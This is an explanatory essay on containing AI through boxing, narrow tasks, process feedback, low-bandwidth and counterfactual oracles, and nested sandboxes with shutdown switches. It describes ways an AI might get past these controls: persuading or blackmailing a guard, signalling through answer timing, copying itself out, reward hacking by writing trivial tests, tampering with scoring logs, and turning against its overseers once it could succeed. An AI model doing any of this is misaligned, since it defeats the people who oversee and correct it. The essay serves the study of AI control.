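# Boxing and restricted action spaces: studying weak AI systems before stronger ones exist

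## What the strategy is and what it is meant to achieve

Boxing means running an AI system so that it can affect the outside world only through a few chosen channels, such as a text window that one person reads. It is one of the older proposals in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Developers build modern AI systems largely by trial and error, rewarding behaviour that looks good, and they cannot reliably tell from the finished system how it will behave in new circumstances. If such a system became more capable than its makers while pursuing a goal they had not intended, they might be unable to correct it or switch it off. Alignment is the effort to make a system's aims match those of the people who build and use it, and nobody yet has a method that is sure to work on systems more capable than people.

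One cautious strategy is to start with AI systems too weak to do much damage. Developers isolate these systems, limit them to a few possible actions, give them narrow tasks, and reward them for steps that people approve rather than for results in the world. They hope to learn enough from these systems, or get enough useful work out of them, to handle stronger ones later.

### The basic terms

Bloom and Multicore's *AI Boxing (Containment)* describes boxing as the attempt to isolate a powerful AI so that it can communicate only with a human liaison, and only in a limited way. The box may be a computer with no network connection and no control over machinery, or a simulated world where people can watch for hostile behaviour before the system can affect the real one. The system must be unable to break out or to persuade the liaison to release it. Some channel out of the box always remains, because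 a system with no output would be useless.

The action space is the set of outputs or operations a system can choose from at each step. A program that checks mathematical proofs and can answer only "valid" or "invalid" has an action space of two outputs. A coding agent with a command line and an internet connection can type any command, so its action space includes sending emails, renting servers and copying files, whether or not its developer intended this. Boxing and a small action space are separate choices. A developer can put the coding agent on an isolated machine, where it can still type any command but can't send anything out.

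Other restrictions concern training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and receives numerical scores, called rewards, which make high-scoring behaviour more likely in future. Outcome feedback is a reward based on what happened after the system acted, while process feedback is based on how good a proposed step looks to an overseer before anyone knows its results. Suppose the system writes code for a shop's website. With outcome feedback, the developer runs the code, measures the server load and waits to see what customers report in the first hour. With process feedback, the developer scores the code based only on reading it and the system's explanation of it.

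In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Holden Karnofsky (2022), who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out that a system rewarded for accomplishing a task can gain by manipulating anything that affects the measured result. A system rewarded for a plan that looks good can gain only by influencing one fairly simple event, a person reading and approving the plan. Process feedback does not require anyone to see how the system thinks. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, concluded from a long exchange with Karnofsky that the method would still apply if a system brainstormed unseen for five hours and then proposed an email, so long as it had no internet access or human contact during those hours.

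Process feedback is meant to reduce reward hacking, which *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), defines as getting a high reward in a way the system's designer would not want if the designer understood it. In one of the paper's experiments, a language model had to turn a programming problem into test cases and then write code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but overly simple tests that all had the same right answer, which made them trivial to pass. The reward rose, but the code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. This is a multi-step hack because the high total reward required both the easy tests and the code that exploited them. A chatbot flattering its user is a single-step hack, because one pleasing reply earns the reward by itself.

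Goal misgeneralisation is a different fault, and it can occur even when every reward is correct. The system learns a goal that fits the training signal but differs from the intended goal in new situations. For example, a game-playing agent might practise only on levels where the coin is at the right-hand end. The rewards on those levels do not distinguish between getting the coin and running to the right, and an agent that has learned to run right will go past a coin placed elsewhere. Byrnes thinks that something similar could happen under process feedback. Good expectations about the future help a system predict what an auditor will approve, because the auditor's beliefs are somewhat related to what will happen. Training could therefore strengthen preferences about the future that go well beyond the next approval. These preferences would do no visible harm until the system met a situation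 in which acting on them and pleasing the auditor required different actions.

### Where the idea comes from

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, doubted as early as 1993 that confinement would work. He argued that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would eventually escape by offering advice that seemed helpful. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied the oracle, an AI system that acts only by answering questions, and Roman Yampolskiy proposed ways to tighten confinement.

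Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) classes these ideas as capability control, which limits what an AI can do, as opposed to motivation selection, which shapes what it aims at. *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, lists boxing alongside three related methods. Incentive methods arrange a system's surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating. Stunting limits its abilities or its information. Tripwires are hidden tests that shut the system down if it crosses a set boundary. Bostrom recommends capability control only as a supplement to motivation selection. John Danaher, in a commentary for the IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of technology, notes that on Bostrom's account developers must have either kind of control in place before a system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be impossible to constrain.

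The training side of the strategy has a separate origin in approval-directed agents, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. In chess, it would play the moves that the overseer thinks are good, even where better ones exist. The quality of its decisions is therefore limited by the weaker of the agent and the overseer. Christiano proposed starting with a simple agent and a simple overseer and strengthening both together. Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organisation Ought, later argued for supervising a system's reasoning step by step. Karnofsky took up process-based training in 2022, crediting Christiano as the main source, and Farquhar and colleagues have since developed a version of it into a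 training method called MONA.

### Karnofsky's "limited AI"

Karnofsky (2022), in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, grouped several such restrictions under the name "limited AI". He first compares two tasks a developer might set: writing the code a particular person would write in the same position, and writing whatever code achieves a certain goal, including code much better than any person could produce. The first task leaves far less room for surprises. The second rewards anything that works, foreseen or not, and Karnofsky considers it likely to produce dangerous ambition.

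Limits can also apply to a system's aims or its knowledge. A short-sighted system might seek power only over the next few hours, so it would have no reason to behave well today to gain more power next year. A narrow system might help with alignment research but understand too little human psychology to deceive anyone. An unambitious system might have unintended aims that it can satisfy easily, so that the only result is some strange behaviour. Karnofsky's earlier post adds systems without situational awareness, which do not understand what they are or the circumstances in which they run.

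He hoped that limited systems could do large amounts of research on aligning less limited ones, patch security holes before a dangerous system exploits them, or demonstrate the risks convincingly. Developers might also combine several limited systems. A slow system could consider hundreds of possibilities for each line of code, a fast one could learn to imitate its choices, and others could divide up the tasks and summarise the results. The combined system would be much more powerful than any of its parts, and possibly more dangerous.

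Karnofsky's reservations are more about competition than engineering. He guessed that people would eventually build very powerful systems whose limits made them relatively safe, but that systems without those limits would be even more powerful. A system that can do alignment research might also be just as able to do research on larger models. Whether the head start helps safety then depends on what the leading developers do with it.

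### The chain of claims

The strategy depends on four claims: people can enclose weak systems, enclosed systems can do useful or instructive work, what people learn from them applies to stronger systems, and the strategy gains enough time to use what they learn. Someone who gave each claim an 80 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, would give all four together about a 41 per cent chance. In practice the claims are in tension, because weaker and narrower systems are easier to enclose but less useful and less informative about their successors.

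Boxing is most plausible for a system that has no drive to get out. Such a system might still get slightly outside its box by accident, score better because it has internet access, and so learn to do it more boldly. Byrnes thinks ordinary computer security can prevent this, but that containing a system already trying to escape is very hard. Bloom and Multicore also think a box is unlikely to hold an AI of human level or above in the long term. The person guarding the box may be the weak point. In role-plays over text chat, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Justin Corwin each played an AI trying to persuade a human guard to release it. Yudkowsky played 5 games and Corwin played 26, and they succeeded in many of the games, but not all. The games are poor evidence about weak software because the players were people acting as a superintelligence, but they do show that someone's judgement can be influenced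 through text alone.

It is harder for a system to be useful than to be instructive. A useful system must produce output worth having, and *Superintelligence 13* notes how hard it may be to limit an AI enough to make it safe while keeping it useful. Researchers can learn from a system even when it fails at its task. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, learned something about reward hacking from a model that wrote worthless tests.

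The claim that lessons carry over to stronger systems is the easiest of the four to challenge. Karnofsky compared the safety research of 2022 to studying human medicine only on laboratory mice, because the systems of the time were not advanced enough to show the deception and manipulation that most worried him. A system might also behave well while it is weak or watched and turn harmful once it could succeed, which researchers call a treacherous turn. He suggested looking for "scaling laws for alignment" by varying the accuracy of supervision, the severity of penalties and the size of the model, and recording how often unintended behaviour appears. But he expected the results to depend heavily on whether a system understands its situation and has a real opportunity to overpower its supervisors, and systems with both are too dangerous to experiment on. The strategy depends less on this claim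 where limited systems do the safety work themselves, since whether a security patch is correct does not depend on what produced it.

How much time boxing gains depends partly on other developers. *Superintelligence 13* compares boxing, stunting and tripwires to a slowdown in AI research, because they delay the problem and the controlled system may be overtaken as soon as someone less careful builds an unconstrained one. The guide adds that this view may be too pessimistic, because a controlled system could be nearly as useful as an uncontrolled one with the right goals, or could at least help people reach a more stable situation.

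### Three aims

People who recommend boxing may want to prevent harm now, to learn about AI, or to delay the point at which alignment failures become fatal. Discussions often don't distinguish these aims, although a setup that serves one may do little for another.

Preventing harm is the aim most visible in current practice. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported in October that the company had cut off this access after a series of incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the following month, makes containment in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) the first stage of the company's precautions. Frontier models are a company's most capable ones, so these measures use boxing without the other half of the strategy, which is to study weak systems first. They succeed if nothing harmful gets out, even if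 nobody learns anything.

Developers may need to let a weak system behave badly in order to learn from it. Karnofsky describes an imaginary company that gives a system the chance to seize control of a virtual environment. The company promises to spend $10 million running that environment whatever the system does, with no penalty for a takeover. It believes the system is too weak to escape into the real world, so a takeover of the virtual environment would serve as a warning. Farquhar and colleagues wanted researchers to understand another method, MONA, before anyone needed it. In 2025 they advised developers not to train existing systems with it, because the dangers were still limited and it could reduce performance.

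A commenter replying to Barak and Edelman argued that a deliberate focus on narrow systems could help delay the point at which alignment difficulties become fatal, significantly though not indefinitely. The commenter's other reasons were that AI systems will probably have their greatest advantage over people in short-term, well-defined decisions, as Barak and Edelman also hold, and that checking work is often easier than producing it. This kind of delay requires many developers to hold back, whereas a single laboratory can run an instructive experiment. Delay also doesn't by itself make the eventual stronger system safer, because the alignment problem would remain if nobody worked on it in the meantime.

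## Choosing a task narrow enough to enclose

A developer who wants to box an AI system must first decide what it will do there. The task largely determines how much the system has to know, how long it has to run, and what has to pass in and out of the box. Mathematics suits a box better than almost any other work, but the AI systems that solved several famous mathematical problems in 2026 were not narrow.

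### Four tests for a task

A task suits a boxed system if people can check the answer without putting it into effect, since otherwise every check lets the system act on the world. Mathematical proofs meet this condition because mathematicians can write them in Lean, a programming language in which a computer confirms that each step follows from the ones before. Reinforcement learning suits mathematics for a similar reason. As The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) explained, right and wrong answers are much easier to define there than in creative writing, philosophy or ethics. A person must still make sure the statement proved in Lean is equivalent to the one mathematicians set out to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out, because otherwise the result could be a correct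 proof of the wrong theorem.

The task should also require little knowledge of people, since a system that can predict how the people guarding it think is better able to mislead them. Calculating the load on a bridge, which takes physics, meets this requirement better than negotiating the price of the steel, which takes some idea of what the supplier wants and fears.

The task should end when the system finishes an answer or reaches a set limit on computing time. The limit is necessary when the system may never find an answer, as when it tries to prove a false conjecture. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a practical reason to keep tasks short. Long-running models can solve hard, open-ended problems, but their persistence gives them more chances to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use of one such model, OpenAI saw new kinds of failure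 that its earlier tests had not caught, and it paused access.

The last test is whether the system can do the work without a live connection to the outside world. A live connection is riskier than a stored copy of the web because even a request for a page sends information out. A stored copy gives the system plenty to read, but it is no use for a task that depends on tomorrow's prices or a customer's reply.

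A task can pass these tests to varying degrees. The tests also cover only the task, not the system doing it, which can be far more capable than the task requires.

### Narrow goals and narrow competence

A system can be narrow in its goals or in its abilities. The commenter who replied to Barak and Edelman recommended systems with scoped, short-term goals, "without necessarily having specifically limited competence". Such a system might know chemistry, law and human psychology but aim only to finish the proof it was given. Drexler's comprehensive AI services also combine broad knowledge with bounded tasks. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is narrow in its abilities and cannot write a persuasive email, whatever its goals may be.

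Narrow competence offers some protection even if training has given the system the wrong goal, because the system can't do much to pursue it. Relying on a narrow goal instead allows a more useful system, but the developer has to be right about what the goal is, and giving the system a short task does not guarantee that its goal is short-term.

The commenter described one way training could make a system's goal extend further into the future. Suppose a system tampers with the logs used to score its code, and the developers discover this weeks later, label it as bad behaviour and train on it. The system may learn not to tamper, or it may learn only to avoid tampering that the developers would later notice. The second lesson requires a goal that extends weeks ahead, although the developers only wanted a short task done.

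Narrow competence also has a weakness, because skills overlap. A system that writes excellent software already has many of the skills it would need to break into other people's software.

### The Navier–Stokes equations in 2012 and 2026

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2012 paper on oracles gave the example of a domain-limited oracle skilled at the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and at little else. An engineer could use it to design a wing, and it would need no information about the engineer.

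Systems of roughly this kind now exist. Neural networks trained on earlier fluid simulations can predict a new flow in under a second on modest hardware, and for some uses they approach the accuracy of conventional solvers. Most of the networks useful to industry cover a single case, such as the airflow around road cars, and it is unclear how well they would do on anything else.

In September 2026, OpenAI used a very different system on the same equations to settle a theoretical question: whether a fluid that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents, working in parallel, proved that this can happen. In their solution, a smooth outside force acts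 on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit while its energy stays finite. The agents took 88 hours. They could run code and read a cached copy of the internet, and OpenAI kept them isolated and monitored. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, spent a further 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and verifying it.

The task passes all four tests, but the system was nothing like the oracle of 2012. The Deep View's *A future OpenAI model is already breaking new ground* quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that the company had been training it for "general purpose intelligence". Other results that year came from general models too. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a long-standing conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The company stressed that it was a general-purpose reasoning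 model, not one trained specifically for mathematics. In August, as The Decoder reported, Astra solved ten open problems and wrote each proof in Lean, using about $2,000 of computation at OpenAI's public prices. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also presents the model as the state of the art in browsing, software engineering and cybersecurity, which are skills a system would need to break out of a box.

Narrower methods are still in use. According to Forkast, a team led by Anima Anandkumar at Caltech released a solution for fluids without viscosity on 7 September, using a neural network with physical laws built into its training instead of a general language model. But a general system solved the prize problem itself, so its developers had to rely on isolation, monitoring and whatever goals the system had, rather than on limits to its knowledge.

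That isolation applied only while the agents were running. Quanta Magazine traced the approach to earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians in Madrid, and agents without access to the literature might not have found it. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on related problems with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, suggested that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have benefited from work the pair had done using OpenAI's models. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the work before its release, but could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. To limit what a system knows, a developer therefore has to control the training data as well as the connection.

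The agents also sent 2.7 million messages while solving the Navier–Stokes problem, far more than anyone could supervise by reading, and Lean checked only the final proof. The groups were not fully separate either, since OpenAI's researchers used the company's coding tool, Codex, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to others.

The proof has few uses outside mathematics so far, and Kovac reported in *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* that practical applications may be years away, if they ever arrive. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Deep View that the same amount of computation might go towards new materials or cures for diseases. Those tasks would be worth more to most people, but a computer cannot confirm that a cure works by checking the argument for it.

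### STEM AI

Narrow competence may not arise by itself, but a developer could try to create it. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, described one such plan, called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to make sure it was not reasoning about anything else. A model that had never learned how people behave would be much less able to trick them. Hubinger also suspected that learning to model agents such as humans makes a system more likely to become an agent itself.

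Restricting a model to scientific problems is not quite enough, because it might still create another model that reasons about other things. For instance, it might answer a hard question in computing by writing a learning program, with no guarantee that the program would share the original model's limits. Hubinger suggested that developers could either try to prevent the model from running any internal search for ways to achieve a goal or make sure that any such search was short-sighted. Both remedies require developers to see inside the model well enough to check whether they have worked. Without such safeguards, Hubinger expected that the best-performing STEM systems would, in the limit of training, develop goals that put them at odds with people.

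Solving a narrow task could still bring very large benefits. Hubinger gave protein folding and nanotechnology as examples of purely technical problems whose solutions might be worth more than anything other forms of advanced AI could offer. The resulting money or strategic advantage could then support work on aligning more general systems.

STEM AI could not do that alignment work, because it is supposed to be safe because it does not think about humans, and alignment concerns what humans want. Hubinger noted that it was the only one of the eleven proposals with this drawback, which is a serious problem for Karnofsky's hope that limited systems would do much of the research on aligning less limited ones. STEM AI could even make matters worse if the technology it produced made powerful AI easier to build but no easier to align. Hubinger suggested using it to develop technologies that might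 help indirectly, such as whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a brain in software), but doubted how far this would work.

The existing models closest to STEM AI are much less ambitious tools for analysing particular kinds of measurement. Simons Foundation's *These New AI Models Are Trained on Physics, Not Words* (2025) describes several, including AION-1. Their developers hope that researchers will build on them instead of starting from scratch with each new dataset. After the mathematical results of 2026, developers have little commercial reason to attempt the full STEM AI proposal, since models that also learned language, programming and much else became very good at mathematics anyway.

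### The usable middle range

*Bounded AI might be viable*, an essay Mateusz wrote in 2025 at the research group Convergence Analysis, proposes a less strict kind of narrowness. It treats each possible combination of capabilities as a point in a space with two thresholds. Above the lower threshold, a system can deliver a large share of the benefits people expect from superintelligence. Above the upper one, it could have unlimited effects that nobody can interrupt. Mateusz calls the region between them the "Goldilocks Zone" and conjectures that it exists. Systems in it would be very good at some things and poor at others, so each would be useful only in certain fields.

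To judge whether a system is bounded, its developers would specify how large its effects could be, both inside and outside its field, and how easily people could interrupt them. The system counts as bounded if they can infer from this specification that using it will not cause unacceptable damage. Developers who are less certain about the size of the effects must be more certain that they can stop them. They also need to understand the field well, so Mateusz ruled out automating alignment research as a whole, but accepted that a bounded system might do parts of it that people can reliably check. This allows somewhat more than STEM AI does.

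The essay calls many valuable fields high-risk because the skills needed to do great good in them are hard to separate from those that could do great harm. Its examples include medical research, psychotherapy and software for life-critical systems. In such fields the lower threshold may be close to the upper one, or even above it, which leaves no safe range to aim for.

AlphaFold is the essay's best evidence that the range exists. It has helped biologists a great deal and will not cause a catastrophe by itself. Mateusz also relied on the uneven abilities of early 2025 language models such as OpenAI's o1, which could answer doctoral-level questions but could not play noughts and crosses perfectly. Mateusz was unsure how long such gaps would last, and this evidence had weakened considerably by the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI was advertising a single model as the leader in science, software,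 cybersecurity and office work. Developers who want an uneven system will probably have to make one on purpose, for example by leaving politics and society out of the training data for a model that designs drugs.

Researchers would also have to watch what others attach to the model. As Mateusz observed, a model's abilities can grow when it becomes part of a larger system and shrink when someone monitors its reasoning. For example, a model that only writes text can do more once it has a command line.

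### The chip-factory objection

An online debate about boxed training offers an example of how a useful engineering task might fit in a box. Participants discussed a suggestion by the researcher known as davidad to give the training process only information that would be just as likely in a quite different universe, where octopus-like minds made of organosilicon had built the AI and atoms obeyed the Bohr model, an early and now superseded picture of the atom. A system trained this way could learn almost nothing specific to humans. One participant argued that technology was a safe field for such a system and that the restriction need not reduce its performance.

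A critic replied with the example of making faster computer chips. The system would need detailed knowledge of how current factories work, what tools are available and how compilers translate programs. It would also need an English description of what counts as a working processor, and ideally it would discuss the trade-offs with people. A fully general system could also design the factory, buy the land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. The critic thought that only "a few extremely narrow slices" of this work would be the same in a universe with different physical laws.

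The objection is strongest against davidad's version, which withholds even real physics. STEM AI could learn real physics and chemistry, so it could do more of the design. But access to more science wouldn't help with the land, the suppliers or the permits, which require knowledge of people and live contact with them. Human engineers could do those parts and give the boxed system only the calculations. But they would then decide which calculations mattered, and the project could go no faster than they worked.

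The critic also doubted that the slices would be worth much, arguing that proof assistants would not change the world and that no proposed solution to the alignment problem was held up by an unproven conjecture. The critic did see some value in using a boxed system to test alignment ideas safely. The defender of boxing conceded that the loss of performance might be a serious concern, but still wanted experiments to show how much a boxed system could do. That is reasonable, since the size of the loss surely varies by task.

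### Three tasks compared

The four tests give quite different results for a mathematical lemma (a small result used to prove a larger one), a new drug and an advertising campaign.

| Test | Proving a lemma in Lean | Proposing a drug molecule | Running an advertising campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people check the answer without putting it into effect? | Yes, by computer | Partly, by simulation and laboratory tests | No, because they learn what works by showing people the advertisements |
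| Does it need little knowledge of people? | Yes | Mostly; it needs chemistry and biology | No |
| Does it end at a set point? | Yes, with a proof or a time limit | Yes, with a list of candidates | Only if someone sets a closing date |
| Can the system work without live contact? | Yes | Yes for proposing, no for testing | No |

For the lemma, the developer can limit the system to submitting text to the proof checker. An unexpected method would be a reason to worry in most kinds of work, but it matters little here because the checker accepts only valid steps. People can concentrate on whether the theorem is stated correctly and whether the checker has a flaw that a system could exploit. *GPT-6.2 Astra Proves a 20-Year-Old Maths Theorem in 94 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model completed 49 of 56 research-level tasks that involved writing known mathematics in Lean. One was an algebra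 theorem from 2006, for which the model invented its own proof after the published route reached a dead end.

The drug molecule is a harder case. Mateusz describes a laboratory assistant that reads the literature, sets up a computer search for promising compounds and tests them on organoids, small pieces of lab-grown tissue that imitate organs. The assistant must be able to understand research and design experiments, but it must not be good at persuading people or have the computing skills to copy itself elsewhere. A trustworthy outside person or non-AI automated system would approve each experiment before it ran. The search would favour compounds similar to ones that scientists had already tested.

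A developer could make this task much easier to box by having the system only propose molecules and leaving the experiments to chemists. The answers would still be harder to check than a proof. A search that optimizes too hard for a high score may find a compound that looks excellent in simulation but turns out to be disastrous. Some harms appear only after years or in a few patients, so Mateusz would still require long trials in animals and people. Knowledge of how molecules affect the body could also help someone design a poison, and keeping the system off the internet would not prevent that.

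The advertising campaign fails on almost every count. The system has to watch how the public responds and adjust what it shows them, so it needs both live contact and a good understanding of what persuades people. Mateusz would forbid the drug assistant that understanding, but an advertiser would pay for it. A developer could box one slice of the job by having the system write ten slogans from a stored brief and then stop. But nobody could tell from reading the slogans which would sell the most. Using sales figures to train the system to write better slogans would make it better at influencing people through short pieces of text, which is also the skill it would need to talk its way past a guard.

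## Limiting what the system can say and do

After choosing a task, developers must decide where the system will run, what it can read, what it keeps from one job to the next, what form its answers take and which tools it can use. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered such precautions in their 2012 paper on oracles and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, because people act on its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke noted that a capable oracle in a perfect box could still try to get out by pretending to be benevolent, by bribing or blackmailing people, or by giving answers whose later effects would lead someone to release it.

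### Building the box

The strictest physical isolation is a computer with no network hardware. A leading model in 2026 runs on many linked chips in a data centre, so its developers mostly rely on software barriers. These include virtual machines, which imitate separate computers, and firewalls, which block traffic. They are cheaper and more flexible than physical isolation, but they depend on a lot of code, any part of which may contain a flaw.

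Any stored copy of the web or other background data should be read-only. If the system could write to it, it could leave notes for later runs or alter a source that people trust.

Developers can also restore the system to a saved starting state after each question. A chatbot that talks to the same engineer every day for a month could learn what persuades that engineer, but one that is reset has no memory of earlier conversations to learn from. The reset has to cover files, logs and anything else the system can write to, though the engineer will still remember every conversation. For stricter control, developers can seal the overseer in a room with the computer and end the episode when the door opens.

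Designers can also restrict the form of the answer. For example, an engineer who needs the thickness of a steel beam can use a small program to discard any output except a whole number of millimetres between 1 and 500. The system then cannot add a comment or a request.

Tools let a system take actions, so developers need to decide what each tool permits. A calendar tool might let a system read appointments but not create them, or draft an invitation that a person must send. A command line is much harder to restrict. Approving actions one at a time also misses harm that builds up over several of them. OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model in 2026 and restored limited access after adding monitoring of the full sequence of actions in a task.

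### Measuring the channel

In information theory, a system that picks one of N possible outputs sends at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question. It sends less if the reader could have guessed the output.

| Output | Number of possible outputs | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One item from a list of 100 | 100 | about 6.6 bits |
| A beam thickness from 1 to 500 mm | 500 | about 9 bits |
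| A ranking of all 100 items on a list | about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ | about 525 bits |
| 1,000 tokens of text | 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 15,600 bits |

The last row assumes a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models build text from. Each token carries up to 15.6 bits, so an output can carry up to 15.6 bits times its number of tokens.

Small changes to a question can widen the channel a lot. Asking for a full ranking of 100 drug candidates, instead of the best one, makes the channel almost 80 times as wide. Repeated answers also add up, so a system that answers yes or no once a minute can send as much information in 11 days as it could in a single 1,000-token reply. If the system can also choose which second within a minute to reply, a yes-or-no answer and its timing can together carry almost 7 bits instead of one, so a careful developer would release every answer at a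 fixed time.

A narrow output channel is good protection against a system copying itself out. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, occupies 8 trillion bits, and sending them out in 1,000-token replies would take more than 500 million replies. Persuading someone takes far less text, since a few sentences may be enough to change their mind.

### Why a short answer can still do great harm

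The number of bits in an answer has little to do with the stakes of the question. Suppose a hospital asks a boxed system whether a new drug is safe for children, and doctors follow its advice. A wrong "yes" is only one bit, but it could injure thousands of patients.

The harm an answer can cause depends on what people will do in response. If a system picks one of 100 bridge designs that engineers have already approved, the worst it can do is pick the worst approved design. If nobody has checked the designs, an equally short answer could lead to a bridge that falls down.

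A very narrow channel can also make an answer harder to check. A one-word verdict gives a person no reasoning to examine, whereas a long proof in Lean contains everything the checker needs. Developers can therefore allow a wide channel when a simple program reads the output, but they have more reason to narrow it when the reader is a person, because people can be persuaded.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

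Armstrong and O'Rourke designed two oracles to stay safe under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that each oracle was arbitrarily intelligent and maximised its reward, that escape would bring the highest possible reward, and that at least one possible output would eventually lead to its release. An oracle free to say anything would therefore choose such an output.

A low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that its designers believe cannot lead to escape. In the extreme case, the list is "yes" and "no". Designers who want more general answers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter answers. Nobody knows that length, so the designers would have to guess low and accept a less useful oracle.

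Armstrong and O'Rourke gave the example of asking an oracle which company's shares will do best over the next week. The oracle names a company, people act on the answer, and at the end of the week they rank the companies by performance. With N companies on the list, the reward for naming the one that finishes in place r is (N − r)/(N − 1), which ranges from 1 for the best performer to 0 for the worst. The episode ends once the oracle has received this reward.

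The reward must not depend on anything after that. If an oracle's reward covered many questions, it could give a series of answers that were each harmless but together led to its release. Using several oracles raises the same problem. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for half the answer and another for the rest. Each half would come from a list of 32 safe messages, but nobody would have checked the 1,024 combinations, and one of them might be dangerous. If people can verify and reward the first half before they run the second oracle, the two have no opportunity to collude. The design therefore works best on questions that people can break into small parts and check one by one.

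This oracle can also make its own answers come true. If investors buy whatever share it names, their buying may raise the price. Good questions are those whose best answer would be the same even if the oracle never gave it, a property Armstrong and O'Rourke call "top answer preserving". An eclipse forecast has this property, but a widely followed share tip may not.

Some useful questions, such as which research project on a list is most promising, have no obvious right answer even in hindsight. For this question, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggested funding both the oracle's choice and another project picked at random. The oracle's reward would depend on how much better its choice turned out, which people could judge subjectively. To predict their judgement well, the oracle would need knowledge of people, which the designer of a box would prefer it not to have.

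### The counterfactual oracle

The counterfactual oracle can give long answers, because its safety depends on when it receives a reward. Someone asks it about a quantity that a machine can later measure, such as a share price in three months. After it answers, a random process decides whether anyone will read the answer. Usually someone reads it, but only after the oracle has shut down with a reward of zero. Occasionally the answer stays hidden, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. In that case, an automated system waits three months, compares the answer with the actual price and gives the oracle its reward.

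If *o* is the oracle's answer, *F* is the true value and *E* is the erasure, the reward can be −(*F* − *o*)² when *E* happens and zero otherwise. The average reward is highest when *o* equals the expected value of *F* given *E*. For example, if the price after an erasure is equally likely to be 80 or 120, the best answer is 100. People read the answer only when *E* does not happen, and the reward is then zero whatever they do, so the oracle cannot raise its reward by influencing them, even by tricking someone into releasing it.

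Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the predictions were erased, the companies made profits of 25, 24, 23, down to zero. When the public saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the published prediction was 6. The network learned only from erasures. Its error in those cases fell to zero, but its error on published predictions did not, because it was predicting what would happen if nobody knew the prediction.

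That inaccuracy is a drawback of the design. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions could have scored perfectly by predicting 10.5 for the same company, but only because publishing that prediction would have raised the profit to 10.5, so the oracle would have been choosing the company's profit.

Erasing answers more often gives the oracle more training but leaves people with fewer answers to use. If one answer in a hundred is erased, the oracle gets one reward for every hundred questions. After an erasure, people must also find out the correct answer without having seen the oracle's. For example, an oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. Until the correct answer is known, people must not ask another oracle the same question, because the first oracle's answer might then depend on how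 people would react to the second one's.

The design requires an automated judge that the oracle can't manipulate and an oracle that aims for the specified reward. Goal misgeneralisation could undermine the second requirement. An oracle that had learned a different goal might put a persuasive message in an answer that people would read, even though this earned it no reward. The low-bandwidth oracle is safer in this respect because it can only give answers from the list, whatever its goal.

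### Two nested sandboxes

A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses a way to reverse this incentive. The developer gives the system the main goal of being shut down, with useful work as its second choice, and places the system inside two nested sandboxes.

The inner sandbox is deliberately weak and the outer one is as strong as possible, with a simple off switch between them. A system too weak to leave the inner sandbox can't reach the switch, so its best option is to do the useful work. A more capable system gets out and uses the switch to turn itself off. The developer may lose the work, but a system with worrying abilities is no longer running.

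For this to work, every ability that worries the developer must be enough to open the inner sandbox. If the developer fears that the system will gain unrestricted access to the web, a single visit to a chosen public page could trigger shutdown. If the developer fears manipulation, they could supply puzzles about what other people are thinking, and solving them would give the system access to the switch. The puzzles would have to be easier than manipulating the people at the other end of the text channel.

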